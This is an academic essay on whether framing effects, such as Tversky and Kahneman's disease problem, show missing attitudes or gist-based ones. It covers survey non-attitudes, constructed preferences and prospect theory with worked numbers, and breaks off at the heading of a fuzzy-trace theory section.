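# Framing effects as evidence of gist-based attitudes rather than missing attitudes

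## The disease problem and what it is taken to show

A framing effect occurs when people's choices or judgments differ between two descriptions of options that the questioner intends to be equivalent. Shoppers may think better of meat labelled 95% fat-free than of the same meat labelled 5% fat. Patients may be more willing to have an operation when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied such effects since the early 1980s. The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

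Most researchers accept that the effect exists, but they disagree about what it reveals about the people who show it. Some conclude that a person whose answer changes with the wording had no attitude on the matter. Others conclude that the person had one and applied it to the question as the wording presented it.

### The two versions of the problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave brief classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. In one problem, the students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. Two programmes could combat it, and the students had to treat the estimates of each programme's effects as exact.

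A group of 152 students chose between programmes A and B, which the questionnaire described by the number of lives saved (the gain frame). A second group of 155 read the same story and chose between programmes C and D, which were described by the number of deaths (the loss frame).

| Frame | Programme | Outcome as described | Share choosing it | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A (sure option) | 200 people saved | 72% | 200 |
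| Gain | B (gamble) | 1/3 probability that 600 people are saved, 2/3 probability that nobody is | 28% | 200 |
| Loss | C (sure option) | 400 people die | 22% | 200 |
| Loss | D (gamble) | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that 600 people die | 78% | 200 |

The last column gives the expected value of each programme, which is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

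- A: 1 × 200 = 200 saved.
- B: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 saved.
- C: 400 die for certain, and 600 − 400 = 200 saved.
- D: (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400 expected deaths, which again leaves 200 saved.

A and C are the same programme described in two ways, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are gambles with the same probabilities of the same results. Yet 72% of people chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and only 22% did when it was described in terms of deaths.

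Equal expected values do not oblige anyone to be indifferent. As Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out, the standard theory of rational choice works with utilities, meaning how much each outcome is worth to the chooser, and these need not rise in step with the number of lives. Write u(200) for the worth of 200 survivors. A person who prefers A to B then has

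u(200) > 1/3 u(600) + 2/3 u(0).

Somebody cautious about gambling with lives can reasonably prefer A to B, but the same person should prefer C to D. Somebody who prefers D to C assigns the gamble a higher expected utility, and so should prefer B to A. No single set of utilities for numbers of survivors allows a person to prefer A in one frame and D in the other.

Each student saw only one version of the problem, so the percentages compare two groups and do not record any individual changing their mind. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, describes the respondents to the second version as selected at random, so it is reasonable to treat the groups as alike. On that assumption, 72% would take A and 22% would take C, so between 50% and 72% would take A in the gain frame and D in the loss frame. Kühberger's figure of about three-quarters of participants showing the effect is therefore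 roughly the most that the data allow.

People who answered both versions provide more direct evidence. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that the same respondents answer inconsistently even when they see the two questions within a few minutes. These respondents were typically puzzled by their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a perceptual illusion, which persists after the viewer learns that it is one. They give no percentages for this observation, so it does not show how common the reversal is within individuals.

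The basic finding has held up. Kühberger counts hundreds of papers reporting the effect, and the meta-analyses he reviews find that changing the task alters the size of the effect but does not eliminate it.

### The requirement that wording should not matter

The students' answers conflict with a principle that decision theorists call invariance, or extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) state it in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They add that the chooser, on reflection, decides whether two descriptions present the same problem. A person who would agree, on seeing both versions side by side, that they are equivalent should make the same choice whichever one they see alone.

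Invariance is a very weak requirement, which is why its failure attracted so much attention. Tversky and Kahneman list four substantive assumptions behind the standard theory and rank them by their appeal. Many theorists have given up the assumption that a chooser should ignore circumstances in which every option has the same outcome. Some have given up transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Invariance and dominance, the rule against taking an option that is worse in some respect and better in none, both seem essential. Theorists had answered earlier anomalies by dropping one of the weaker assumptions, but that cannot account for a failure of invariance.

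Breaking the principle can also cost money. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 respondents made two decisions together. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of them. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether the gamble is won or lost. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair.

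People could convert one description of the disease problem into the other with a single subtraction. Kahneman's explanation for why they don't is that they passively accept the formulation they receive. They do not work out a standard version of every problem before answering, just as they do not see at a glance that 137 × 24 equals 3,288. This explains how the wording can affect their answers, but leaves open what the wording acts on.

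### Two inferences from one result

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. An attitude is a lasting evaluation of something, or belief about it, which helps explain what its holder says and does. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) adopt a definition from social psychology on which an attitude is a tendency to evaluate a thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. On their account, people can hold an attitude to a single thing, whereas a preference requires at least two. For example, someone can be fond of dolphins for years without ever having ranked them against wolves.

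The argument is that because the answer changed with the wording, there was no attitude. Its main premise is that an attitude on the matter would have produced the same answer under any fair description. This is a natural expectation, since attitudes are used to explain conduct. A person convinced that officials must never gamble with lives has the same reason to choose C as to choose A. A person convinced that any chance of saving everyone is worth taking will choose B and D. Anyone who would choose A and D seems to be guided by neither conviction, and the percentages suggest that this describes at least half of the students. A similar worry arises in economics, where Kahneman and colleagues read much of the behavioural research as implying that people do not have preferences in the economist's sense.

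The rival inference from the same table is that something stable produced the answers, because they changed predictably. If the students had nothing in mind and answered as if tossing a coin, each option would attract about half of its group, and in groups of this size chance would seldom move the share by more than about eight points. The observed share for the sure option was 22 points above one half in one group and 28 points below it in the other. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, and in 1986 they called such departures from the theory "too systematic to be dismissed as random error." Part of the cause of such a regularity must be something that people bring to the question.

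The percentages alone are not enough to support either inference. The first also requires that attitudes attach to outcomes themselves, however anyone describes them. Kahneman and colleagues reject this premise. They hold that people have attitudes toward mental representations, so a person may feel differently about the morning star and the evening star although both are Venus. If they are right, we should expect attitudes to produce framing effects. The second inference needs a further reason to treat "something stable" as "an attitude". A habit of picking whichever option sounds more pleasant would also be stable, but few would call it a view about epidemics. People with no view also need not choose at random. A hundred and fifty people who had never considered the matter might all lean the same way because they all read the same words.

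Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, given identical statistics framed as either survival or mortality rates. Among the 247 respondents who saw survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw mortality rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. The physicians very probably had attitudes about cancer treatment, but they may have had none about the particular pair of survival curves they had to choose between, so their susceptibility to framing doesn't settle whether the effect reflects gist-based attitudes or missing ones.

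In *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?*, an essay on opinion polls, the political scientist Bartels (2003) accepts half of each inference and concludes that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. In American surveys from 1984 to 1986, 20–25% of respondents said that the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said so of "assistance to the poor". Bartels takes both answers to express real attitudes but denies that they reflect any definite preference about the programmes. His example is looser than the disease problem because the two phrases bring to mind different recipients. Kühberger distinguishes cases of this general kind, where a description stresses one side of an issue, from cases where the options are meant to be equivalent. The disease problem is of the second kind, which is why so much of the argument has focused on it.

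Four views of the result compete:

- People had no prior attitude on the matter, and either gave an answer with no view behind it (a non-attitude) or put a preference together from what the question supplied (a constructed preference).
- People have stable values for gains and losses, and the wording changes the reference point from which they count them, as Tversky and Kahneman's own prospect theory holds.
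- People choose by gist, the simple qualitative meaning they take from the options, such as "some are saved" against "perhaps none are", which is the position of fuzzy-trace theory.
- The two descriptions differ in content, since "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and so a different answer need not be inconsistent.

The same question now arises about language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers have given models prompts, the text a model responds to, that present a choice in both frames, as Tversky and Kahneman did with students. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) found large framing effects in all six models tested. Models' answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated, but *Same Probabilities,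 Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found framing effects larger than that variation. If a model's answer changes with the frame, the model could have no position on the matter, or it could have one that depends on how the prompt presents the options.

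## The case that framing reveals no prior attitude

The view that people often answer questions without having an attitude comes from political science and is older than the disease problem. The first evidence for it appeared in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), where Philip Converse compared the answers people gave when interviewers asked them the same question, in the same words, years apart.

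### Answers that change at random

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed a sample of American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about policies that politicians were fighting over, such as foreign aid, school desegregation and whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have taken the same side both times. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done so.

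Converse found that voters' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If the voters had simply changed their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, because there was less time for a change. He concluded that the public divides sharply on such an issue into people who hold a fixed view and people who pick a side at random each time.

To see how Converse tested this, suppose that 6 people in 20 have fixed views and 14 guess. Half of the guessers will give the same answer the second time by chance, so 6 + 7 = 13 people stay on the same side. The seven who switch are all guessers, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. The 13 who stay are six people with fixed views and seven guessers, so their correlation should be about 6/13, or 0.46. For the real question about private business, he calculated that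 the correlations should be 0.00 and 0.47, and he found 0.004 and 0.49. Other questions fitted less closely, which he put down to a small group of people who were really changing their minds.

Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs, even about issues that have divided politicians for years. In a 1970 essay, he called such people's answers "non-attitudes". *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes these respondents as indulging the interviewer by politely choosing one of the options offered.

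The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a public without any guessers would produce the same figures. If half the public leans to each side, and each person gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time, about 65% of people will repeat their answer from one interview to the next (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65), which is again 13 in 20. The correlation between second and third answers is also still zero among those who switch and close to 0.46 among those who stay. Converse considered a rival explanation in which the unstable respondents were torn exactly down the middle, but he thought it absurd that a question should leave some people certain and everyone else perfectly balanced. Leanings that people express unreliably would produce these correlations without perfect balance, so the correlations cannot distinguish people who have such leanings from people who have no view.

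### Whether vague questions are to blame

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, defended the voters. He treated each recorded answer as the sum of two parts,

x = p + u,

where p is the person's true opinion and u is an error that comes from vague questions and vague answer categories. If the error is fresh at each interview, answers will vary even when opinions do not. In the simplest version of such a model, the observed correlation between two interviews equals the correlation between the true opinions multiplied by the reliability of the question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from true opinions.

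With three interviews, researchers can distinguish changes in opinion from measurement error. If opinions were drifting, the correlation over four years should be lower than the correlation over two. If the correlations are equal, opinions have not changed, and error alone keeps the correlation below 1. The two-year correlation on the private-business question was 0.24. On these assumptions, the question's reliability is also 0.24, and the corrected correlation is 0.24/0.24 = 1. So the pattern that Converse attributed to guessing could equally come from stable opinions measured with error.

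Achen's estimates led him to attribute nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions. He also corrected the correlations between issues, and found the highest values between the two civil rights questions and between foreign aid and isolationism. A habit of agreeing with everything is unlikely to explain these correlations, because a consistent respondent had to agree with one statement in each pair and disagree with the other. He found that the amount of error differed only slightly between kinds of respondent, as one would expect if the questions caused it.

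Converse had already offered evidence against this defence. People who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard questions about it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. If people who care about an issue answer a question consistently, it is hard to blame the question's wording for other people's unstable answers. Zaller and Feldman add that later studies, which measured political awareness with tests of knowledge, did find less chance variation among the more aware. They also complain that "measurement error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of.

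Even if Achen was right about the surveys, his argument does little to explain framing effects. Errors that fall equally in both directions largely cancel out in a group of 150 people, so they cannot move the share choosing the sure option from 72% to 22%. The numbers in the disease problem are also exact, which makes vagueness a less likely explanation.

### Answers built when the question arrives

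Zaller and Feldman reject the assumption, shared by Converse and Achen, that a person who has an attitude on an issue has a single, settled one. They hold that most people have a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and that these often conflict. When asked a question, people recall some of their considerations, partly by chance and partly because something has recently brought them to mind. They then average the ones they recall and answer accordingly. Someone with little time or interest may answer from a single consideration.

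This explains how a person's answers can be unstable and still carry information about their views. If 80% of their considerations on an issue are liberal and 20% are conservative, and they draw one at random each time they are asked, they will give the liberal answer four times in five. Their answers vary around a stable average.

To examine people's considerations directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey whose respondents answered questions about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans twice, a month apart. Interviewers asked some respondents what had gone through their minds as they answered, and asked others to talk about the issue before answering. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of the second, whose instructions encouraged them to think more widely. In May, one teacher called for more government spending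 because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education.

Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all pointed the same way over the two interviews repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time. Those whose remarks split evenly repeated it 50% to 59% of the time, although these groups contained only 7 to 11 people. People's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether they would repeat their answer. Zaller and Feldman infer that people are often unaware of the conflict as they answer, because seeing the question one way keeps them from seeing it the other way. The same could be true of someone who reads only one version of the disease problem and feels no difficulty answering it.

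The theory also covers the effects of context. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite work by Tourangeau and colleagues in which such effects averaged 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they thought important, and did not appear among others.

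Two results count against treating the theory as universal. Zaller and Feldman expected people who stopped to think to give more reliable answers, but their data did not confirm this. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that changing a question's frame altered the pattern of support in only two of four policy areas. He later acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. In the disease problem, the theory allows "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to bring different considerations to mind, but it doesn't explain why the first should favour caution and the second a gamble.

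Psychologists reached a similar position by studying bets. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average:

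- Likely win: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9.
- Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9.

Given a bet with a likely win and a long shot, people chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the likely win asked more for the long shot. These people's preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result but found it again after controlling for 13 possible flaws.

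Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversal. They thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, which is also a sum of money, and adjust downwards too little for the odds. When choosing, people give the odds more weight. As this explanation implies, reversals fell in a later test, from 41% to 24%, when cash prizes were replaced with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

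Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options construct their preferences, using methods that vary with the task, rather than reading them off a "master list". On this view, a student had no preference between the programmes before reading the disease problem, so it is a mistake to ask which one the student *really* preferred. This need not be a criticism of the student. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people must construct preferences at least some of the time, and that rationality depends on whether they do it reasonably.

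In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater extends Slovic's claim about difficult choices to the whole mind. He argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires, and that they improvise their thoughts from moment to moment. Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), reviewing the book, quote his verdict that "common-sense psychology isn't true". If he is right, the members of Congress in Converse's comparison have no more of an inner store than the voters do. One kind of evidence Chater uses, according to a review in Times Higher Education, is that psychologists can trick people into defending a political position opposed to the one they supported ten minutes earlier.

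Yet Chater expects people to stay roughly in character as they improvise. He compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by referring to earlier ones and reinterpreting them. In an interview with Nautilus, *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths*, he adds that past experience creates habits of thought that can be hard to break. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, similarly discuss how people's choices can affect what they later prefer. These habits and precedents last, and they help explain what a person says next. Someone who defines an attitude as a lasting tendency to evaluate things in a certain way could accept much of Chater's account and still say that people have attitudes.

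### Kahneman's remark about underlying preferences

Sceptics can also quote Kahneman, one of the inventors of the disease problem. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he says that when people learn they chose the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, and have to decide again, they usually respond with "embarrassed silence". He attributes the original choices to System 1, his name for fast, automatic thinking, which produces the reactions that saving lives for certain is good and that deaths are bad. He says most people have no moral intuition about the problem that comes from System 2, which is slow, deliberate thinking.

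He makes the same point with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling's students rejected giving rich parents a larger tax reduction per child than poor parents. They also rejected charging childless poor people as large a surcharge as childless rich people. But a reduction for having children and a surcharge for not having them are the same difference in tax, described from opposite starting points. So the students wanted this difference to be no larger for the rich than for the poor under the first description, but larger for the rich under the second. Their rule of favouring the poor led to contradictory conclusions about how much tax each family should pay.

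Kahneman concludes that in these cases "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame". A bias is normally a departure from something, as when a faulty scale misreports a person's weight, but taken alone, Kahneman's sentence means that people had no prior view for the frame to distort. The silence of people who have seen both versions fits this. If they had a settled ranking of the two programmes, the comparison should have allowed them to report it.

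But he goes on to write that "our preferences are about framed problems" and that moral intuitions are about descriptions. If so, people do have preferences. The students who wanted to favour the poor held that view under both descriptions of the tax, and it would be odd to say that they had no attitude to rich and poor. They lacked an attitude to the tax schedule itself. Similarly, people may consistently welcome a sure rescue and recoil from a sure death without ranking the programmes by their results.

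The two readings are compatible because they concern different things. Kahneman denies that people have a preference between outcomes but accepts that they evaluate outcomes as described, which resembles Bartels's view that citizens have attitudes without preferences. The passage therefore supports only part of the sceptical case. The silence is weak evidence for anything stronger, since Kahneman doesn't report how many people fell silent, and people with two strong, conflicting reactions might fall silent just as people with no reaction would.

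### What a directional effect counts against

Writers on both sides of this debate tend to run together three different claims:

- People's answers are random.
- People build their answers on the spot from stable materials.
- Nothing stable lies behind people's answers.

A directional framing effect, in which one wording reliably pushes people towards the sure option and the other towards the gamble, counts most clearly against the idea that people answer at random. If respondents were a mixture of guessers and people with fixed views, as Converse proposed, the same percentage should choose the sure option in both frames, because neither kind of person responds to the wording. Converse expected his random respondents to keep answering at random if the question were reworded. In the disease problem, 22% of the loss-frame group chose the sure option. Even if all of them were guessing, an equal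 number of guessers would have chosen the gamble, so guessers could have made up at most about 44% of the group.

The effect is what we would expect if people build their answers from stable materials, because different words call up different considerations or precedents, and the same words call up similar ones in most people. It is still possible that no student had ranked the two programmes before reading about them. Sceptics who claim only this have a strong case, because few people already have a view on how to fight an imaginary epidemic.

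The regularity of the effect also shows that something stable lies behind the answers. It could be as slight as a habit of picking whichever option sounds more pleasant, or as substantial as a lasting horror of condemning identifiable numbers of people to certain death. Percentages from two groups cannot distinguish between these possibilities. To argue that people have no prior attitude because they construct their answers, a sceptic has to show that they construct them from something as slight as that habit.

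## Prospect theory and stable values measured from a reference point

Under prospect theory, framing effects could reflect lasting values for gains and losses, a more substantial attitude than a taste for pleasant wording. People count these gains and losses from a reference point, which the wording can shift. Kahneman and Tversky published the theory in 1979, two years before the disease problem, to explain choices between money gambles that violated standard expected utility theory.

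### Counting from a reference point

The standard theory assigns a utility to each level of wealth a person might end up with. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, recount that this puzzled Kahneman, who asked Tversky why the theory ignored changes in wealth. Tversky remembered that the economist Harry Markowitz had attached utilities to changes, and the two soon adopted the idea. Kahneman saw it as an example of a general feature of perception, which picks up changes and differences more readily than constant states.

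The reference point is the level from which a person measures outcomes, counting those above it as gains and those below it as losses. A worker who expected a $1,000 bonus and receives $600 may see a gain of $600 if they count from no bonus, or a loss of $400 if they count from the bonus they expected.

The theory divides a choice into two stages. In the first, called editing, people simplify the options and sort the outcomes into gains and losses. They may round the numbers or ignore whatever the options have in common. One of the 1979 problems describes a game that has a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before it starts, players must choose whether they will get 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000 if it continues. Players who ignore the shared first step see a sure thing and a gamble, but over the whole game the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000.

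In the second stage, evaluation, people score each edited option and choose the one with the highest score. The theory's equations cover only this stage.

### The value function and the probability weights

The score depends on two functions. The value function converts a gain or loss into a number. It is concave for gains, so each extra dollar gained adds less than the one before, and the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. It is convex for losses, so each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. It is steeper for losses than for gains, which is known as loss aversion. The weighting function replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

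*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) measured both functions in 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions. On a computer, the students chose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts, then used a finer list to narrow down the sure amount they considered as good as the gamble. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, and considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $42 for certain. The average outcomes were a $50 gain and a $50 loss, so the students were cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. The pattern for gains reversed when the chance of winning was small. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average return.

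Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas to each student's answers and reported the median parameters:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c), where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes the value function curved, and the coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A gamble with one nonzero outcome has a value of w(p) × v(x). The 1992 version of the theory changed the rule for gambles with several outcomes because the old rule could favour a plainly worse option. The two rules have the same form in the disease problem.

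Loss aversion appeared most clearly in gambles that mixed wins and losses. To accept an even chance of losing $50, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $101. In another comparison, Tversky and Kahneman made the bad outcome of an even gamble $30 worse and asked how much better the good outcome would have to be to make up for it. When the bad outcome was a loss, the answer was $62. When they added $70 to all the fixed amounts, which made every outcome a gain but kept the differences between those amounts the same, the answer fell to $29. This is good evidence that people treat zero as a boundary.

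### The disease problem in numbers

In the gain frame, the theory assumes that people count from a reference point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain. In the loss frame, they count from a reference point at which nobody dies, so every death is a loss. The 1992 medians then give these scores:

| Frame | Programme | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A (sure option) | 200^0.88 | 106 |
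| Gain | B (gamble) | w(1/3) × 600^0.88 = 0.336 × 278.5 | 94 |
| Loss | C (sure option) | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −2.25 × 194.9 | −439 |
| Loss | D (gamble) | w(2/3) × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = 0.564 × (−626.6) | −353 |

A scores higher than B, and D scores higher than C because −353 is the smaller loss. The same pair of functions therefore yields both majority choices, which no single set of utilities for numbers of survivors could do. The outcomes in which nobody is saved or nobody dies add nothing to the scores because v(0) is 0, an assumption Kühberger considers unrealistic.

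Loss aversion doesn't explain the preference for the gamble in the loss frame. It multiplies both loss-frame scores by 2.25, so removing it changes them to −195 for the sure option and −157 for the gamble, and the gamble still scores higher. Kühberger's definition of loss aversion includes making riskier decisions when facing losses, but in these formulas the riskier choice comes from the value curve and the probability weights.

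Of the two, only the curved value function is essential to the explanation. If people used the true probabilities and only the value function were curved, they would still prefer the sure option in the gain frame (106 to 93) and the gamble in the loss frame (−418 to −439). If the value function were straight and only the weights were distorted, they would prefer the gamble in both frames, though by less than two points in the gain frame. The weights mainly make the gamble more attractive in the loss frame.

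### What stays fixed and what the wording moves

On this account, the students already had the value function and the weights, and the wording set the reference point. Supporters of the theory can call the function and weights an attitude because they are lasting and help explain the students' choices. They also apply well beyond epidemics, since functions measured with dollars reproduce the majority's answers about lives. Such an attitude is stable but format-bound, meaning that it can be observed only relative to how a question represents the outcomes.

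When the chance of winning or losing was 50% or more, all 25 students in the 1992 experiment were mostly cautious about gains and mostly willing to gamble over losses, so a general attitude to risk does not explain their choices. Students who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be bolder about losses, although the correlations were weak. Unlike the percentages from the disease problem, these results show the same individuals being cautious about gains and bold about losses, as the theory requires. However, the results come from separate gambles, not from two descriptions of the same one.

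In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints on a landscape. A change of viewpoint can make the lower of two mountains look taller, which shows how a fixed way of seeing can produce conflicting appearances. But a surveyor can measure which mountain is taller, whereas prospect theory gives an outcome no value apart from a reference point. The survival of 200 people has a value of 106 from one reference point and −439 from the other. The theory therefore fits Kahneman's later view that there is no underlying preference behind the frame.

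Prospect theory is also compatible with the idea that people construct their preferences. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman described choice as "a constructive and contingent process", while insisting that human choices are orderly. They could agree with Slovic that no student had ranked the two programmes beforehand, but they also claim that students built their answers from values that they apply to many kinds of gains and losses.

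### How well the predictions have held up

In the summer of 2019, researchers repeated 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They adjusted the sums of money to local incomes and gave every participant all 17 problems. The money was imaginary, as it had been in 1979.

Two of the problems test the reference point directly. In one, people imagine receiving 1,000 and choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, they imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both problems, people end up with either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People who count from the sum they have just received should lean towards the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Answers differed in that direction in all 19 countries.

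The 1979 argument rested on 13 such comparisons between problems. Twelve held up in the combined data, and ten held up in every country. The three that failed in some countries all compared gains with losses in gambles that had at most a 25% chance of producing the gain or loss. With chances that low, people in 1979 had tended to choose the riskier option for gains and the safer one for losses, the reverse of the pattern in the disease problem. The theory explains the disease problem by a switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses. That switch appeared in every country when people chose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between losses of the same sizes.

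Most of the effects (77%) were smaller than in 1979. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of answers, but this figure overstates the evidence for the theory, because it also fits the answers of anyone who follows the standard theory. Only 47% of the pairs fitted prospect theory but not the standard theory.

The evidence is more mixed when large sums of real money are at stake. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average return, but they showed little of the caution the theory predicts when the chance of winning is moderate or high. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, since people who name a selling price for a gamble tend to value it more highly than people who choose between the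 gamble and a sure sum. The casino experiment makes this explanation plausible, but the Beijing results still don't support the part of the theory that explains why people choose the sure option in the gain frame.

The framing effect also held in a large recent test. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 1,697 American adults four problems, in which a disease threatened people, a drought threatened crops, a bad investment threatened savings and a wildfire threatened animals. He found the effect even when the descriptions stated both what would be saved and what would be lost. This confirms the behaviour that prospect theory was developed to explain, but other theories were developed to explain it too.

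### What fixes the reference point

Prospect theory's equations apply only after a person has decided what counts as a gain. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available", although they thought researchers had learned a fair amount about how people represent their options.

The gap matters in the disease problem because the story itself suggests reference points. Both versions begin with an outbreak that will probably kill 600 people. Anyone who counts from that expectation should see survivors as gains in both versions, and choose A and C. Someone who counts from the present, when everyone is still alive, should see only losses and choose B and D. Kühberger points out that lives in the problem can only be lost. Prospect theory predicts a framing effect only if the words "saved" and "die" set the reference point instead of the story, and its equations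 don't imply that they do.

DeKay points out a related problem with wordings such as "400 people will not be saved", which describe deaths in terms of saving people. If most people gambled, a supporter of prospect theory could conclude that they had counted the 400 deaths as losses. If most chose the sure option, the supporter could conclude that they had used 600 deaths as their reference point and worked out that 200 people would live. Because the theory can explain either result, neither gives it much support. DeKay adds that the theory doesn't specify what people infer when a description is incomplete, as the descriptions of both sure options are.

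A researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing people's answers can usually find a value curve that fits them. Critics can therefore suspect that the theory describes the answers without identifying any values people hold.

Supporters have a good reply about the functions, at least. Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from choices about gambles that stated the dollars to be won or lost, and did not adjust them to fit the disease problem. In the problem with the imaginary 1,000 or 2,000, the starting sum is also explicit, and people's choices shift as the theory predicts. But the agreement with the disease problem is less impressive than the decimals make it look, because with the same weights, any exponent below about 0.99 predicts the sure option in the gain frame, and any exponent up to about 1.4 predicts the gamble in the loss frame.

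The functions also predict that the framing effect will shrink or disappear when the gamble is very likely or very unlikely to succeed. This prediction could easily turn out to be wrong, and a habit of choosing the more pleasant wording gives no reason to expect it. Suppose one programme will save 60 of the 600 people for certain, and the other has a 10% chance of saving everyone. The gamble has the higher value in both frames, 52 against 37 when people count survivors and −486 against −571 when they count deaths. If the choice is instead between saving 540 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving everyone, the sure option has the higher value in both frames.

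It is harder to show that any particular person holds these functions, because a median curve can summarise a group well and still describe few of its members. Kühberger objects that prospect theory makes no allowance for error, so taken literally it predicts that everyone will choose A in one frame and D in the other. About a quarter of the students in each group chose the other option. He also reports that Huizenga and colleagues (2023) tested formal models of four explanations of the framing effect against each other and found that most people fitted a hybrid.

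In an interview that Starmer and Sugden quote, Kahneman calls prospect theory "a pretty good theory in a very limited domain" and credits its importance to a few ideas, mainly the reference point and loss aversion, more than to its equations. Loss aversion plays no part in the disease problem, so the theory's explanation of that problem depends on the reference point. To complete the explanation, a supporter has to show why the word "saved" leads people to count from 600 deaths, and that depends on how people interpret the description.

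## Fuzzy-trace theory and choice by gist

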